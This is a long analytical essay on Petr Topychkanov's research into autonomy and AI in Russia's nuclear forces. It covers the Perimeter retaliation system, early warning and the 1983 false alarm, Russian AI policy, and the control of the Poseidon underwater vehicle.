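# Petr Topychkanov on Russian military AI and autonomy in Russia's nuclear forces

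## Topychkanov's work and Russia's official aims for military AI

Petr Topychkanov is a Russian arms control researcher who writes about nuclear weapons and how new technologies affect the balance between nuclear powers. He earned a doctorate in history at Moscow State University in 2009, and from 2006 to 2017 he worked on nonproliferation at the Carnegie Moscow Center, a think tank. He then moved to IMEMO, the Russian Academy of Sciences' institute for world economy and international relations, and in 2018 to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). PIR Center's *Topychkanov, Petr V*, a short profile apparently from May 2025, lists posts at IMEMO, SIPRI and Moscow State University.

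Topychkanov's views on artificial intelligence (AI) in Russia's nuclear forces come from two texts. One is "Autonomy in Russian nuclear forces", an eight-page essay that SIPRI published in 2019 in a volume on AI and nuclear risk. The other is SIPRI's *AI, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, a 2020 report that he wrote with Vincent Boulanin and three other colleagues. One of its chapters has a section on Russia. Outsiders can't tell which sentences are his, so the findings should be attributed to all five authors.

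A few web searches in English and Russian found no later work by him on military AI, though they could easily have missed an article or a talk. In *Assessing the modernization of nuclear postures*, an article from 2020 or later, Topychkanov argued that nuclear powers were widening the role of their nuclear weapons to cover conventional and even cyber attacks. The article's abstract does not mention AI.

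In his 2019 SIPRI essay, Topychkanov mainly argues that Moscow has used autonomy widely in its nuclear forces without handing decisions to machines. It is used in command and control (the people, procedures and links that carry orders to the forces), missile defence, early warning and, more recently, strike weapons. Yet it "has never replaced the human in the loop", meaning that a person still takes or approves the decisive step. Topychkanov opens the essay by calling Moscow reluctant to give autonomy a central role in the nuclear forces as a whole. He closes it by calling autonomy central to two parts of those forces, early warning and Perimeter, the reserve command system for retaliation. Quoting only one of these statements would misrepresent his view.

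He also defines nuclear force systems broadly, as anything that helps deter an adversary from attacking Russia with nuclear or conventional weapons. This covers strike weapons, missile and space defences, reconnaissance and targeting, early warning, and command and control. He also includes the systems that protect nuclear forces and sites, training facilities, and the equipment that checks whether nuclear personnel are healthy and reliable. He thought autonomy was promising in all of these areas, so "AI in the nuclear forces" can refer to a sentry robot or a training simulator. The claim that a human stays in the loop matters most for the decision to fire, and it can't mean the same thing for every system, since no officer approves each step of a radar's signal processing.

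### The basic terms

Topychkanov often uses "autonomy" to cover automation as well. An automated machine carries out a fixed task by preset rules, such as taking a set action when a certain signal arrives, while an autonomous one carries out a task without human input by responding to its surroundings, as an underwater vehicle does when it steers around an uncharted obstacle. In a single sentence, he describes Soviet missile defence and early warning as almost fully automated and calls autonomy a required part of their design. So his reports of wide autonomy in Soviet systems should mostly be read as describing fixed rules running on old computers.

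Machine learning software derives its rules from data instead of having programmers write them. With enough radar echoes labeled "missile" or "bird", it can learn to tell the two apart, though its developers may be unable to explain how.

A second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate after a nuclear first strike. Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear power has an incentive to strike first. Second-strike capabilities support strategic stability because a country gains very little by striking first if its victim can always retaliate. The Soviet Union and the United States included this principle in a joint statement in 1990. Topychkanov adds that the means of ordering missiles to fire must survive along with the missiles, which is why the Soviet Union set out to automate part of its command system.

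### Official aims from 2017 to 2019

On 1 September 2017 President Vladimir Putin said in a national open lesson that AI brings colossal opportunities and threats that are hard to predict, and that whoever leads in it "will become the ruler of the world". Commentators in Russia and abroad took this as proof that a great-power race had begun and that Russia was ready for it. Topychkanov and his co-authors were more cautious, pointing out in the 2020 SIPRI report that Russia took years to turn the remark into policy.

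The Defence Ministry took a modest first step in March 2018, when it presented a ten-point plan at a conference. The plan called for a consortium for AI and big data, a national AI centre, and an AI laboratory at Era, the ministry's new research campus at Anapa in southern Russia. It also called for expertise in automated systems and a state system of AI education. The ministry would follow AI development abroad, hold war games, check new technologies against AI requirements, and discuss AI at military forums and an annual conference.

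The five authors rightly declined to call the ten points a strategy. A strategy for military AI would state which missions Russia wants AI for, or at least whether it wants AI for any. The ten points do neither and deal only with building basic competence. The authors did not know whether the ministry was working on anything more complete. Russia adopted a concept for AI-enabled weapons in July 2022, but it appears to be secret.

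By the authors' account, the State Armament Programme for 2018–27, Russia's ten-year plan for re-equipping its forces, gives priority to automated command and control, battlefield control systems, battlefield visualisation and robotics. These priorities are uncertain because the authors' source is a 2015 study by a Moscow think tank, which predates the programme. Moscow classifies its armament programmes, as Bondar (2026) notes in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington.

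In October 2019 Russia issued a national AI strategy with goals for 2024 and 2030, which the government had prepared with the bank Sberbank. Topychkanov and his co-authors describe it as a first draft, but *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019), an English translation from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, shows that it was issued by presidential decree. The strategy covers research, software, data, computing power, staff and regulation, but not military uses. The funding was also civilian, with 125.3 billion roubles ($1.9 billion) for AI, big data and quantum technology together coming from the digital economy programme for 2019–24.

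The authors found this silence remarkable because Putin had seemed to treat civilian and military AI as closely linked in 2017. They concluded that the government was keeping the two apart for the time being. Another possible explanation is that the military plans are in documents the state does not publish.

### Russia's position on autonomous weapons

Because Russia had so few domestic documents on the subject, the authors turned to Russian diplomats' statements at the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons. Russia had argued for years that the talks made no sense without a clear definition of these weapons, and used this argument to resist more formal and binding negotiations. In a 2018 paper, it finally defined an autonomous weapon as unmanned equipment, other than a munition, that performs military and support tasks by remote control, autonomously or by a combination of the two.

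The authors called the definition ambiguous. It covers a drone that a pilot steers from take-off to landing, but would seem to exclude a flying bomb that picks its own target, because that is a munition. Russia added that the definition did not cover existing highly automated systems, including drones, arguing that these already comply with humanitarian law.

The Russian delegation doubted that anyone could develop criteria for how much human control is enough, and wanted each state to set its own standards. In the Russian view, responsibility lies with the person who operates or programs the system and orders its use. Topychkanov and his co-authors inferred from this that Russia does not consider direct human supervision necessary for responsible use. They suggested as a motive that Russia, like other nuclear powers, has or is developing strategic weapons, including the Poseidon underwater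 vehicle, that run without continuous supervision once someone has activated them.

The official standard fits poorly with the 2019 essay. A person could meet the standard by programming a weapon and then sending it off, which is a much weaker requirement than having a person approve the decisive step. Topychkanov's claim describes Russian practice up to 2019, a practice that Russian diplomats had declined to turn into an international rule.

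### What Russia could build, and what it had built by 2020

The SIPRI report credited Russia with cheap and widespread internet access, strong teaching in mathematics and programming, and good software companies in computer vision, voice recognition and cybersecurity. It listed more problems than strengths. Herman Gref, the head of Sberbank, spoke of a "massive shortage" of people and put the number of AI researchers in Russia in 2017 at 6,000 to 6,500. The report compared this with the more than 10,000 people Amazon employed on its voice assistant Alexa. The comparison is loose, since Amazon's figure counts employees of every kind, but it still points to a real gap. Russia also lacked good training data and depended on foreign suppliers for AI chips and 5G equipment.

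According to the authors, Russian officials seldom discussed the problems of corruption and state control openly. Their example is Skolkovo, the "Russian Silicon Valley" near Moscow. Five years after it opened, about 30,000 people reportedly worked there, with investment from Microsoft and IBM. Then corruption cases and state interference drove talent and investors away, and sanctions after the annexation of Crimea in 2014 made matters worse. The Defence Ministry hoped that Era, with plans for more than 800 laboratories and other facilities, would solve some of these problems. The authors reserved judgement on Era and concluded that Russia would struggle to compete at the level of China or the United States.

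They also drew up an inventory of AI in Russia's nuclear deterrent, with eight entries:

| System | Task | Status in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| National Defence Operations Centre | Collecting and organising information | Deployed |
| Kasatka avionics for aircraft and drones | Detecting submarines and surface, ground and air targets | Deployed |
| Perimeter | Launching retaliation on sensor data that indicate a nuclear attack | Deployed |
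| Guidance for hypersonic cruise missiles | On-board control | Deployed |
| Nerekhta combat vehicle | Guarding sites; can select and attack targets by itself | Deployed |
| Poseidon underwater vehicle | Autonomous travel with a nuclear or other payload | In development |
| Burevestnik nuclear-powered cruise missile | Changing course to avoid missile defences | In development |
| Land-based early-warning radar | Feeding the automated command of the Aerospace Forces | In development |

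The table makes Russia look further ahead than it was. Perimeter, which entered service in 1985, counts as AI only if the term covers any elaborate set of preset rules. Some of the official claims are also impossible to check. When the modernised Tu-22M3M bomber was rolled out in 2018, the commander of long-range aviation announced that it had artificial intelligence, but the authors could not establish whether it did or what the AI was for.

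Their finding on machine learning is more useful. Russian developers had only recently taken it up, and the armed forces expected it to help with satellite images and with data from early-warning radars and satellites. They inferred that the technique still had no place in strategic command or in the delivery of nuclear weapons. The inference is reasonable, but it rests on one ministry web page not mentioning such uses. Dmitry Stefanovich, a researcher at IMEMO, has described AI technologies that Russia "uses or plans to use" to improve missile warning and to make the control of nuclear weapons more robust. That would bring AI closer to command than the 2020 inference suggested, but his description doesn't separate current uses from planned ones, and "AI" may again include plain automation. SIPRI (2024) distinguishes more carefully between traditional AI, which has long been part of nuclear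 weapon systems, and advanced AI, which is the source of concern.

### Aims since the invasion of Ukraine

In February 2024 Putin signed about 40 pages of changes to the national AI strategy. TASS, the Russian state news agency, quoted a passage citing the "unilateral restrictive measures" of unfriendly countries as one reason for the changes. The new targets closely match the weaknesses of 2020. According to Bondar, Russia wants to raise its computing capacity from 0.073 to 1 exaflop by 2030 and the number of AI specialists who graduate each year from 3,048 in 2022 to 15,500. The strategy names the United States and China as the leaders, and Russia plans to adapt models that others have built.

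Russia's pursuit of military AI, meanwhile, became more public. In 2025 Putin asked for domestically made AI in automated command systems and for a new armament programme that would build AI into weapons on a large scale. The Defence Ministry, which had set up an AI department in 2021, convened a technical council in September 2025 to develop a management system for drones. That November, Putin called for a national headquarters to direct the spread of AI across regions and industries. He created another coordinating body in February 2026, as reported in TASS's *Putin establishes presidential commission on AI development*.

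The Moscow Times (2024) reported that Defence Minister Andrei Belousov had named command systems that use AI as one of four conditions for success in modern war. In June 2026 he told war correspondents that bringing AI into the military was one of his ministry's priority projects, according to RIA Novosti's *Белоусов заявил о приоритетности проекта по внедрению ИИ в военную сферу* (2026). The examples in Sputnik's *俄国防部长：将人工智能引入军队是俄罗斯国防部的优先事项之一* (2026) are all uses of AI in drones, for image recognition, automatic target acquisition and navigation.

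The war has pushed Russia's military AI work towards drones. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* cites a Russian colonel's figure that unmanned aircraft carry out up to 80 per cent of fire missions. The military has therefore put less work into a single automated command system and more into small programs for particular jobs. One of them, Glaz/Groza, turns drone footage into firing data for artillery and cuts the time between detection and impact from hours to minutes. Russian specialists rate their image and signal processing as ready or nearly ready for field use and their language software as experimental. Under Russian doctrine, AI advises commanders, who make the decisions.

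This rule probably no longer holds at the front. Bondar judges that Russia has likely used a fully autonomous weapon, the V2U drone. Ukrainian technicians found none of the parts an operator would need to control it, but found a computer able to run target-selection software. Russia also still depends on foreign hardware despite the sanctions. Of 705 AI-related components she counted from Russian unmanned systems, more than half came from American companies.

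None of this evidence concerns nuclear weapons, and officials seldom connect them with AI. Reuters reported that when Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov was asked at a Moscow conference whether Russia could stay secure in an era of AI competition, he said its advances in nuclear deterrence would protect the country for decades.

The latest change is a proposal Putin made on 26 November 2026 to update the national AI strategy. Balakirev (2026), in *Путин предложил обновить стратегию РФ по ИИ, рассчитанную до 2036 года*, describes the strategy as running to 2036, but the version in force runs to 2030, so 2036 may be the end date of the new one. Luan (2026), in *普京：俄需更新2036年前人工智能国家战略*, reports that Putin also wants rules on what AI agents may not do without human control and participation. At the UN in 2018, his diplomats had doubted that anyone could write such criteria for weapons. The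 November speech was about the economy, data centres and Russian-made models, and the reports of it mention no military application of the rule.

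## Automated early warning and the Perimeter retaliation system

A missile fired from the United States takes about half an hour to reach Russia. Soviet designers understood in the 1950s that people could not process radar data fast enough to track one. In his 2019 SIPRI essay, Topychkanov says this is why they automated missile defence and early warning, which uses satellites, radars and computers to detect an incoming attack. He cites assessments that research and development on the two systems from the 1950s to the early 1970s cost more than the Soviet missile and space programmes combined.

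General Ivan Anureev, a consultant to the Soviet General Staff, described the computers' work in the early 1970s. A single radar echo may be noise in the receiver, so the computer compares many observations and discards random errors. It calculates the target's altitude, direction, speed and time to impact from its angle and range. It also turns the operators' commands into instructions for the radar. In missile defence, it could select within microseconds which of several targets to hit first. A mistake at this stage could mislead everyone further up the chain.

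In 1972 Soviet designers drew up a plan for a single multilayered warning network. Topychkanov describes the result as a network of warning satellites and over-the-horizon radars, which detect distant launches by bouncing signals off the upper atmosphere. But Pavel Podvig, an independent specialist on Russia's nuclear forces, writes in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002) that the over-the-horizon radars disappointed and never played a significant role. The network relied on satellites and on more conventional radars around the edge of the country, which pick up warheads as they approach.

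### Launch on warning

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles after an attack is detected but before it lands. Topychkanov calls it the main principle of Soviet nuclear planning until the end of the Cold War, because Moscow doubted that its arsenal would survive a massive American strike. A false alarm could start a war. Operators would have had little time to analyse the warning data and almost none to check it independently.

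Podvig (2025) disagrees, writing in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that Soviet leaders considered launch on warning in the late 1960s, when they first examined their nuclear strategy seriously, and rejected it. They chose to absorb an attack and then retaliate. American missiles of the 1970s were too inaccurate to destroy most Soviet silos, and Soviet radars, which stood on Soviet territory, could not give the leadership much time. In the early 1980s Moscow began moving to "launch from under attack", in which it would still wait for nuclear explosions on its soil but could fire while more warheads were on their way.

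*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, also presents launch on warning as the main Soviet option, as Topychkanov does. Podvig's later account is more convincing because he explains how the procedure allowed for delay. After an alarm, the leaders would hold a conference call and could issue a "preliminary command". This connected the circuits that carry a launch order, which are physically disconnected in peacetime, but did not launch any missiles. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions, before the leaders decided whether to fire.

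### The false alarm of 1983

At about half past midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite system Oko ("Eye") reported five missiles coming from the United States. The officer in charge of its command centre, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. According to the 2020 SIPRI report by Topychkanov and his co-authors, he reasoned that nobody starts a war with only five missiles, and he knew the system's technical limits.

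In his 2019 essay, Topychkanov gives Petrov less credit for preventing a nuclear war than many people do. In his account, Petrov's job was to interpret the screen and report, and he had no authority to launch anything. Oko was only one of several sources of warning, and the others did not support the alarm. Topychkanov still thinks the risk was high at that time that a false alarm would lead a person to give the wrong order.

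His essay is inconsistent about whether Petrov could check the data. In the main text Petrov has no chance to double-check it, but in an accompanying box he and his team cross-check the intelligence and remain uncertain. Podvig supports the version in the box. The crew tested the equipment and software and found no fault, but the satellite's pictures did not confirm a launch.

Podvig considers the danger "somewhat exaggerated". The alarm apparently went automatically to the General Staff, where such alarms arrived fairly regularly, and he finds no evidence that anyone there considered acting on it. Even if they had, they would at most have issued the preliminary command. Petrov was therefore a human in the loop only in a limited sense, because he could tell his superiors not to believe the alarm but could not stop it from reaching them.

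Topychkanov also describes the satellites incorrectly, writing that Oko "consists of two satellites, Oko-1 and Oko-2". He may have confused two generations of spacecraft with two individual ones. Podvig counts seven working satellites on the night of the 1983 alarm, and by January 2002 the Soviet Union and Russia had launched 86 of the first generation. These first-generation satellites could detect a burning rocket motor against the blackness of space but not against the Earth. Investigators blamed the alarm on software that could not cope with reflected sunlight.

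The satellites were also unreliable, and only seven of the first 13 worked for more than 100 days. Each carried an explosive charge that went off if the satellite lost contact with the ground, and 11 of the first 31 destroyed themselves this way before engineers removed the charges in 1983.

This unreliability may have made the system safer, because officers learned to distrust it. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate Russia's land-based nuclear missiles. Only one centre obeyed. In January 1978 a commander demonstrating a radar to a visiting party official ran its computer in training mode without telling his superiors. This set off a false alarm of an attack from China, which reached the General Staff. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes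 before the supposed impact.

Michael Horowitz, writing in the same SIPRI volume as Topychkanov, warns that a future officer in Petrov's position might trust an algorithm too much because it has usually been right. Officers could not be certain that a machine-learning system had assessed an attack correctly, because its workings are opaque, according to *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a post on Podvig's website.

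### Has early warning degraded?

Topychkanov wrote in 2019 that Russia's early-warning system had degraded since the Soviet collapse. The military had given it a smaller role in nuclear command, and launch on warning was no longer central to Russian plans.

This is right for the 1990s. Work on a new radar in Ukraine stopped in 1991. Latvia had an unfinished radar demolished in 1995, and an older one there shut down in 1998, leaving a gap over the North Atlantic that a missile defence radar near Moscow only partly filled. But Topychkanov, publishing in 2019, relied on Podvig's 2002 article for the military's response.

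"Degraded" was an incomplete description of Russia's early-warning system even in 2019, because Russia was by then well into replacing it. RussianSpaceWeb's *Design and operation of the EKS Kupol system* describes satellites that, together with new ground radars, could close the gaps left by the Soviet break-up. Hendrickx explains in *EKS* that the design combines Tundra satellites on long elliptical orbits with others in geostationary orbit. Russia launched the first Tundra in 2015.

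It's less clear how well the new network works in 2026. After Ukrainian drones struck early-warning radars in May 2024, the American weapons expert Theodore Postol said that the attacks were extremely dangerous because Moscow lacked a capable space-based system (Standard, *The US anti-missile system would not intercept a single Russian nuclear warhead*). If he is right, losing a radar matters more to Russia than it would to the United States, and having satellites in orbit does not guarantee reliable warning.

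Russia's stated doctrine has given early warning a larger role. Since 2020, Russia has reserved the right to use nuclear weapons if it has "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are attacking it or its allies. The 2024 version adds a massive launch of "air and space attack means". Podvig reads both provisions as allowing launch on warning, though he thinks their main purpose may be to leave an attacker uncertain. Either way, Topychkanov's remark that launch on warning had lost its central place needs updating.

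### What Perimeter is for

A first strike could kill the Soviet leaders or cut their communications before they acted on an early warning. In 1974 the Soviet government decided to develop Perimeter, which in that case would start mass retaliation with all remaining weapons. It became operational in 1985.

Perimeter may also have discouraged a hasty launch, because a leader who knows that retaliation will follow even after his own death has less reason to fire on an uncertain alarm. Topychkanov and his co-authors report this as one of the system's purposes, relying on the American journalist David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*.

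Perimeter is partly a means of communication. Its command rockets carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. Once launched, they broadcast the firing order and authorisation codes over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes, according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*. Missiles in silos could then launch without any action by their crews. This last step is therefore almost fully automated, and the disagreement is about who or what launches the command rockets.

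Russia froze Perimeter in 1995 without dismantling it, and some of the infrastructure became outdated. Topychkanov describes this as a unilateral step to take nuclear forces off alert. A retired colonel, Mikhail Timoshenko, blamed the freeze on American insistence and connected it with the START I arms treaty. *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*, an American blog post that translated his article, put a question mark after the treaty claim. In December 2011 the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, Sergei Karakayev, confirmed that Perimeter was working again. Topychkanov says that it had been modernised several times and that officials never explained why they revived it.

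### The sequence, step by step

In Topychkanov's 2019 account, Perimeter works through these steps:

1. A person alerts the system, or it alerts itself when sensors on land, at sea, in the air and in space confirm a nuclear attack.
2. It asks the General Staff for a yes or no. If the supreme commander, now the president, is alive and within reach, the General Staff passes the question on and returns the answer.
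3. If the General Staff is silent, the system asks the Cheget, the "nuclear briefcase".
4. If the Cheget is silent too, it asks any command centre of the Strategic Rocket Forces.
5. If nobody has answered, it starts the retaliation.

A negative result at any step should stop Perimeter. Topychkanov thinks the system is unlikely to start by mistake because its sensors must first confirm a nuclear attack, and neither a conventional attack nor a cyberattack would cause them to do so. If it were activated by mistake, authorised commanders would see every change in its status and could cancel it at any stage.

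These safeguards are good against a single failure but weaker if the sensors and the communication links fail together. Suppose a nuclear weapon explodes by accident at a Russian base while a conventional war has already cut many of the links to the capital. The sensors would correctly register a nuclear explosion but might wrongly classify it as an attack. Perimeter would treat the commanders' silence as a sign that they were dead, even though they might only be cut off. Their power to cancel wouldn't help much, since they would presumably need working links to see the system's status and stop it.

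All the command centres would have to be out of reach at once, which is a demanding condition. According to DefenceTalk, Karakayev has also said that new automated control systems will have triple-redundant communication links, which would make an accidental loss of contact less likely. But war is when many links are most likely to fail together from a common cause.

The risk of an accidental launch depends heavily on whether someone has to switch Perimeter on beforehand. In the sequence Topychkanov describes, the system can put itself on alert. In other accounts, a person must activate it first, so several failures happening at once on an ordinary day could not start a launch.

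### Who decides when the leaders are silent?

The two SIPRI texts contain three inconsistent descriptions of Perimeter. The table also includes the version in Podvig's 2001 book, which Topychkanov cites.

| Account | Conditions | Who decides if the leaders are silent |
|---|---|---|
| Topychkanov's 2019 essay | A person or the sensors alert the system, and no command post answers | Nobody has to, though commanders can cancel at any stage |
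| SIPRI's 2020 report, box | The system is on, a nuclear weapon has hit Soviet soil, and the link to the General Staff is dead | The crew of a protected bunker |
| SIPRI's 2020 report, table | Sensors indicate a nuclear attack | Nobody: "automated launch" |
| Podvig's 2001 book | The supreme commander has given permission in advance, sensors record explosions, and the link to him is dead | A central or reserve command centre |

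Topychkanov writes that a human in the loop remains the basis of Perimeter and that the system also allows "fully automated operation". Both can be true of a system with two modes, but not of the same launch. His claim that autonomy never replaced the human in the loop is true of Perimeter if a crew in a bunker has to decide whether to launch. Those officers might refuse, just as all but one of the command centres ignored the mistaken alert in the 1970s. If the launch goes ahead unless somebody cancels it, people have only a veto, which they lose if they are killed or cut off.

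The difference also matters for deterrence, because an enemy might hope that a few isolated officers would hesitate to kill millions of people, but a machine would not hesitate. A machine would also be unable to recognize, as Petrov did, that a reported attack made no sense.

The sources do not carry equal weight. The box in the 2020 report comes from Hoffman's book, and the table's entry comes from a 2014 article in the newspaper Rossiiskaya Gazeta. "Automated launch" may be only shorthand for the complicated process in the box, so it shouldn't count as independent evidence that Russia removed the crew.

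### Did the full system ever work?

Topychkanov reports two views and does not choose between them. The 2001 book concludes that Russia never activated Perimeter's full functions and used only the command rockets. Colonel Valery Yarynich, who had served in the Strategic Rocket Forces and the General Staff, described a fully working system in a 2009 interview and said Russia was still upgrading it.

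The book gives more detail than Topychkanov does. In the original plan, the supreme commander could activate Perimeter at the first signs of an attack, and the command rockets would launch automatically if no order to stop arrived within a set time. The planners rejected this because they might be unable to stop the process once it had begun, which is much the same problem as sensors and links failing together. According to the book, people would launch the rockets from the central command centre or a reserve one.

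Podvig has since added evidence from Soviet documents. In the 1980s, officials discussed turning on an automatic mode in a crisis and telling the enemy about it, presumably to discourage a strike on the leadership. Top leaders did not support the idea, and Podvig concludes that the system never operated in this mode. He acknowledges that no outsider knows how much freedom the officers in the reserve command post would have.

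The two views may be closer than they look, because a system that lets a bunker crew retaliate after the leaders' deaths could be fully operational, as Yarynich said, without ever being automatic. The documents favor Podvig's view for the Soviet period, but they don't cover what Russia has built since.

Timoshenko disagreed, writing that Perimeter assessed the situation and made decisions independently. He also called one of its components "Dead Hand". This counts against Topychkanov's reason for avoiding the name, which is that Russian-language open sources have never supported it. Topychkanov's own footnotes include a Russian article from 2010 with "Dead Hand" in its title. He may have meant that no official source used the name, which would be a better reason to prefer "Perimeter".

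### Claims about the modernised system

In November 2018 Colonel General Viktor Esin, a former chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, said that Perimeter was working and had even been improved, though he doubted how useful it would be after an American first strike. He did not say what the improvements were or whether they changed people's role in the system.

The most serious challenge to Topychkanov's claim came in September 2026, when Danish, British and Russian journalists published documents about a huge underground complex in the Urals. Esina (2026), in *Россия модернизировала систему ответного ядерного удара "Периметр"*, reports that they used Russian procurement papers to trace large deliveries of building materials to "object 1335" between 2018 and 2024. Jeffrey Lewis, an American nuclear weapons expert, identified the site as a Strategic Rocket Forces command post that houses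 Perimeter's control system. Tom Røseth, who teaches intelligence at Norway's military academy, thought Russia was protecting it from new threats after the United States used bunker-busting bombs in Iran.

Construction records can't show who makes the final decision. In *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?*, Khodorkovsky (2026) reports a claim by one of Perimeter's developers that modernisation has made it possible to retaliate without the final human decision once somebody has activated the system in the relevant mode. Mikhail Khodorkovsky is not a neutral source, because he is an exiled opponent of Putin and founded the Dossier Center, one of the groups behind the investigation. But the claim comes from someone who worked on the system, and it describes almost exactly the mode that Soviet planners had rejected.

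If the developer is right, a person still takes a decisive step, but does so before anyone knows whether an attack will come. Topychkanov's "never" would then no longer hold in the ordinary sense of a person approving the launch. One developer's word does not settle the matter, but it makes his claim doubtful for the system in 2026.

Russian commentators have not cleared up whether a bunker crew or a computer would give Perimeter's order to retaliate. Mikhail Khodarenok, a colonel and military commentator, said on 28 September that Perimeter would set off the nuclear forces if contact with the leadership failed after nuclear strikes on Russia. *Эксперт Ходаренок объяснил, в чем предназначение российской системы "Периметр"* (Tyulyubaeva, 2026), which reports his remarks, is compatible with either. Postol thinks Russia probably has an automated system for nuclear retaliation.

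There is much less evidence that Perimeter uses machine learning. On 1 October 2026 the Russian tabloid Life.ru ran a headline about the Dead Hand's "neural network", but the headline does not establish that the system has one. The developer's claim does not require machine learning either, because a few preset rules are enough to launch a rocket when sensors report explosions and nobody answers. Topychkanov and his co-authors noted in 2020 that traditional rule-based software would be enough to automate nuclear command further, and they found it impossible to determine how far Perimeter's upgrades involved AI.

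## Poseidon and the control of unmanned nuclear weapons

Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater vehicle that Russia earlier called Status-6, poses a different difficulty from Perimeter, which automates an order. After Poseidon's order is given, the weapon may travel for days with nobody on board. Lemmer (2022), in *Poseidon*, a brief for the Hertie School in Berlin, writes that it is about 25 metres long and probably carries a 2-megaton warhead. A small reactor gives it practically unlimited range and a probable top speed of 70 knots (130 km/h), compared with about 50 knots for a conventional torpedo.

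In his 2019 SIPRI essay, Topychkanov calls Poseidon an autonomous system that should act on orders from command centres. It launches from a nuclear-powered submarine, and its mission depends on whether it carries a nuclear warhead or surveillance equipment. In theory, people would supervise it from start to end through a trailing wire antenna, a long cable that the vehicle tows to pick up radio signals. Topychkanov's source for the antenna is a Russian article from November 2015 about a design that had just leaked on television. Putin presented the weapon more than two years later, and the finished vehicle may not have the antenna.

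The submarine analyst H. I. Sutton doubts the surveillance role, arguing in *Poseidon Intercontinental Nuclear Autonomous Torpedo demystified* (2019) that Poseidon is closer to a torpedo than to a drone. A drone with unlimited range could leave from a pier and wouldn't need a launch tube on a huge submarine. It would also need thrusters and a buoyancy system for slow manoeuvres, and the leaked drawing seems to show no buoyancy system. Sutton blames some of the confusion on Russian media, which illustrated stories about Poseidon with pictures of Harpsichord, a much smaller battery-powered vehicle. His argument is persuasive, though it relies partly on the same leak as Topychkanov's point about the antenna.

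### Why the link is hard to keep

Sea water conducts electricity and so absorbs radio waves. A signal loses about 63 per cent of its strength over a distance of roughly 250/√f metres, where f is its frequency in hertz. At 10,000 hertz, in the band that navies use to reach submarines, this distance is 2.5 metres. At 80 hertz it is about 28 metres, but a signal at that frequency carries very little information. Neither signal would be usable at 1,000 metres, the depth Poseidon can reportedly reach.

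Navies transmit at these frequencies from very large antennas on land. An underwater vehicle can receive the signals if it has an antenna near enough to the surface, but it is far too small to transmit at the same frequencies. To report its position, it would have to raise a different antenna above the water or use sound, and an enemy might detect either.

Topychkanov asks how Russia could keep such close control without risking the loss of the connection or revealing the vehicle's movements, especially in combat. A trailing wire would not solve this problem, because from 1,000 metres down it would have to be more than a kilometre long. The vehicle would probably have to rise and slow down to use it, giving up the depth and speed that protect it. Commanders also could not supervise the vehicle through a wire that only receives, because they could order it to stop but would not know where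 it was or whether it had received the order.

### One mission from launch to target

Until a submarine launches a Poseidon, people can order, delay or cancel the attack, as they can with any other submarine weapon. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russia Showcases Nuclear Capabilities* (2025) describes a procedure, lasting 15 to 20 minutes, in which the president, the defence minister, the chief of the General Staff and the commander of the service each add a code, and automated systems then unlock the warheads. The description goes back to a 1991 Russian newspaper article, so the details may have changed, and Poseidon may have its own procedure.

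The transit would take more than three days at top speed, or nine days at a quieter 25 knots, compared with about 40 minutes for an intercontinental missile. During those days, commanders with a two-way link could redirect the vehicle or call it back. With a one-way link, they could only transmit a recall, without knowing whether the vehicle had received it. With no link, they could not intervene. Lemmer lists whether the weapon could be recalled as an open question.

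Much depends on what the vehicle does if it receives no signal. Designers could make it wait for a second signal before arming the warhead, so a broken link would end the attack. Or they could make it continue unless it receives a recall. People would then have only a veto, as in the automatic version of Perimeter, and they could easily lose it because a nuclear war would probably destroy the large antennas on land early.

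On its final approach, Poseidon has to enter shallower water, where a recall order might reach it more easily. But it is then close to the enemy's sensors, which makes this the worst place for it to transmit a request for confirmation. If the war ended while Poseidon was on its way, Russia might be unable to stop it from destroying a city.

Some Russian accounts describe a different mission, in which Poseidon waits at sea for an order. The military expert Dmitry Boltenkov told the newspaper Izvestia that it could stay in one place on combat duty and start on receiving a signal, the Chinese news site ifeng reported in October 2026. Lemmer reports rumours of a version called Skif that would launch from the seabed. On such a mission, the decision to attack would come after deployment, and the weapon would stay idle if it lost its communications link. However, Russia would have left a nuclear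 warhead and a reactor unattended at sea. Boltenkov's version also conflicts with Sutton's reading of the leaked drawing, because a vehicle without a buoyancy system would have difficulty staying still in open water.

### Navigation and the decision to attack

A vehicle that corrects its course or steers around an obstacle is autonomous in navigation. It would be autonomous in the use of the weapon only if it could choose whether to attack or which target to attack. Writers on Poseidon often fail to distinguish the two. *POSEIDON Reported to Have 2MT Warhead*, an item from the defence publisher Mönch, argues that because remote-control signals penetrate water poorly, Poseidon would have to operate autonomously in every mode, presumably including nuclear attack.

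A Poseidon on a preset course to a preset port decides to attack only in a weak sense. Humans make the decision at launch, as they do with a ballistic missile. Nobody approves the explosion of the missile's warhead after launch either, yet few people would say that the missile decided to attack. The main difference is that several days pass between a Poseidon's launch and its attack.

In July 2018 the Russian Defence Ministry said that Poseidon would also fight aircraft carrier groups. Because these groups move, Lemmer points out, the vehicle would need either updates from Russian command or its own means of tracking the target, such as passive sonar, which listens for the noise of ships. If it relied on sonar alone, software would have to distinguish a carrier from a tanker and choose when to detonate, which would be real autonomy in the use of a nuclear weapon. Some analysts doubt that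 Poseidon can do this.

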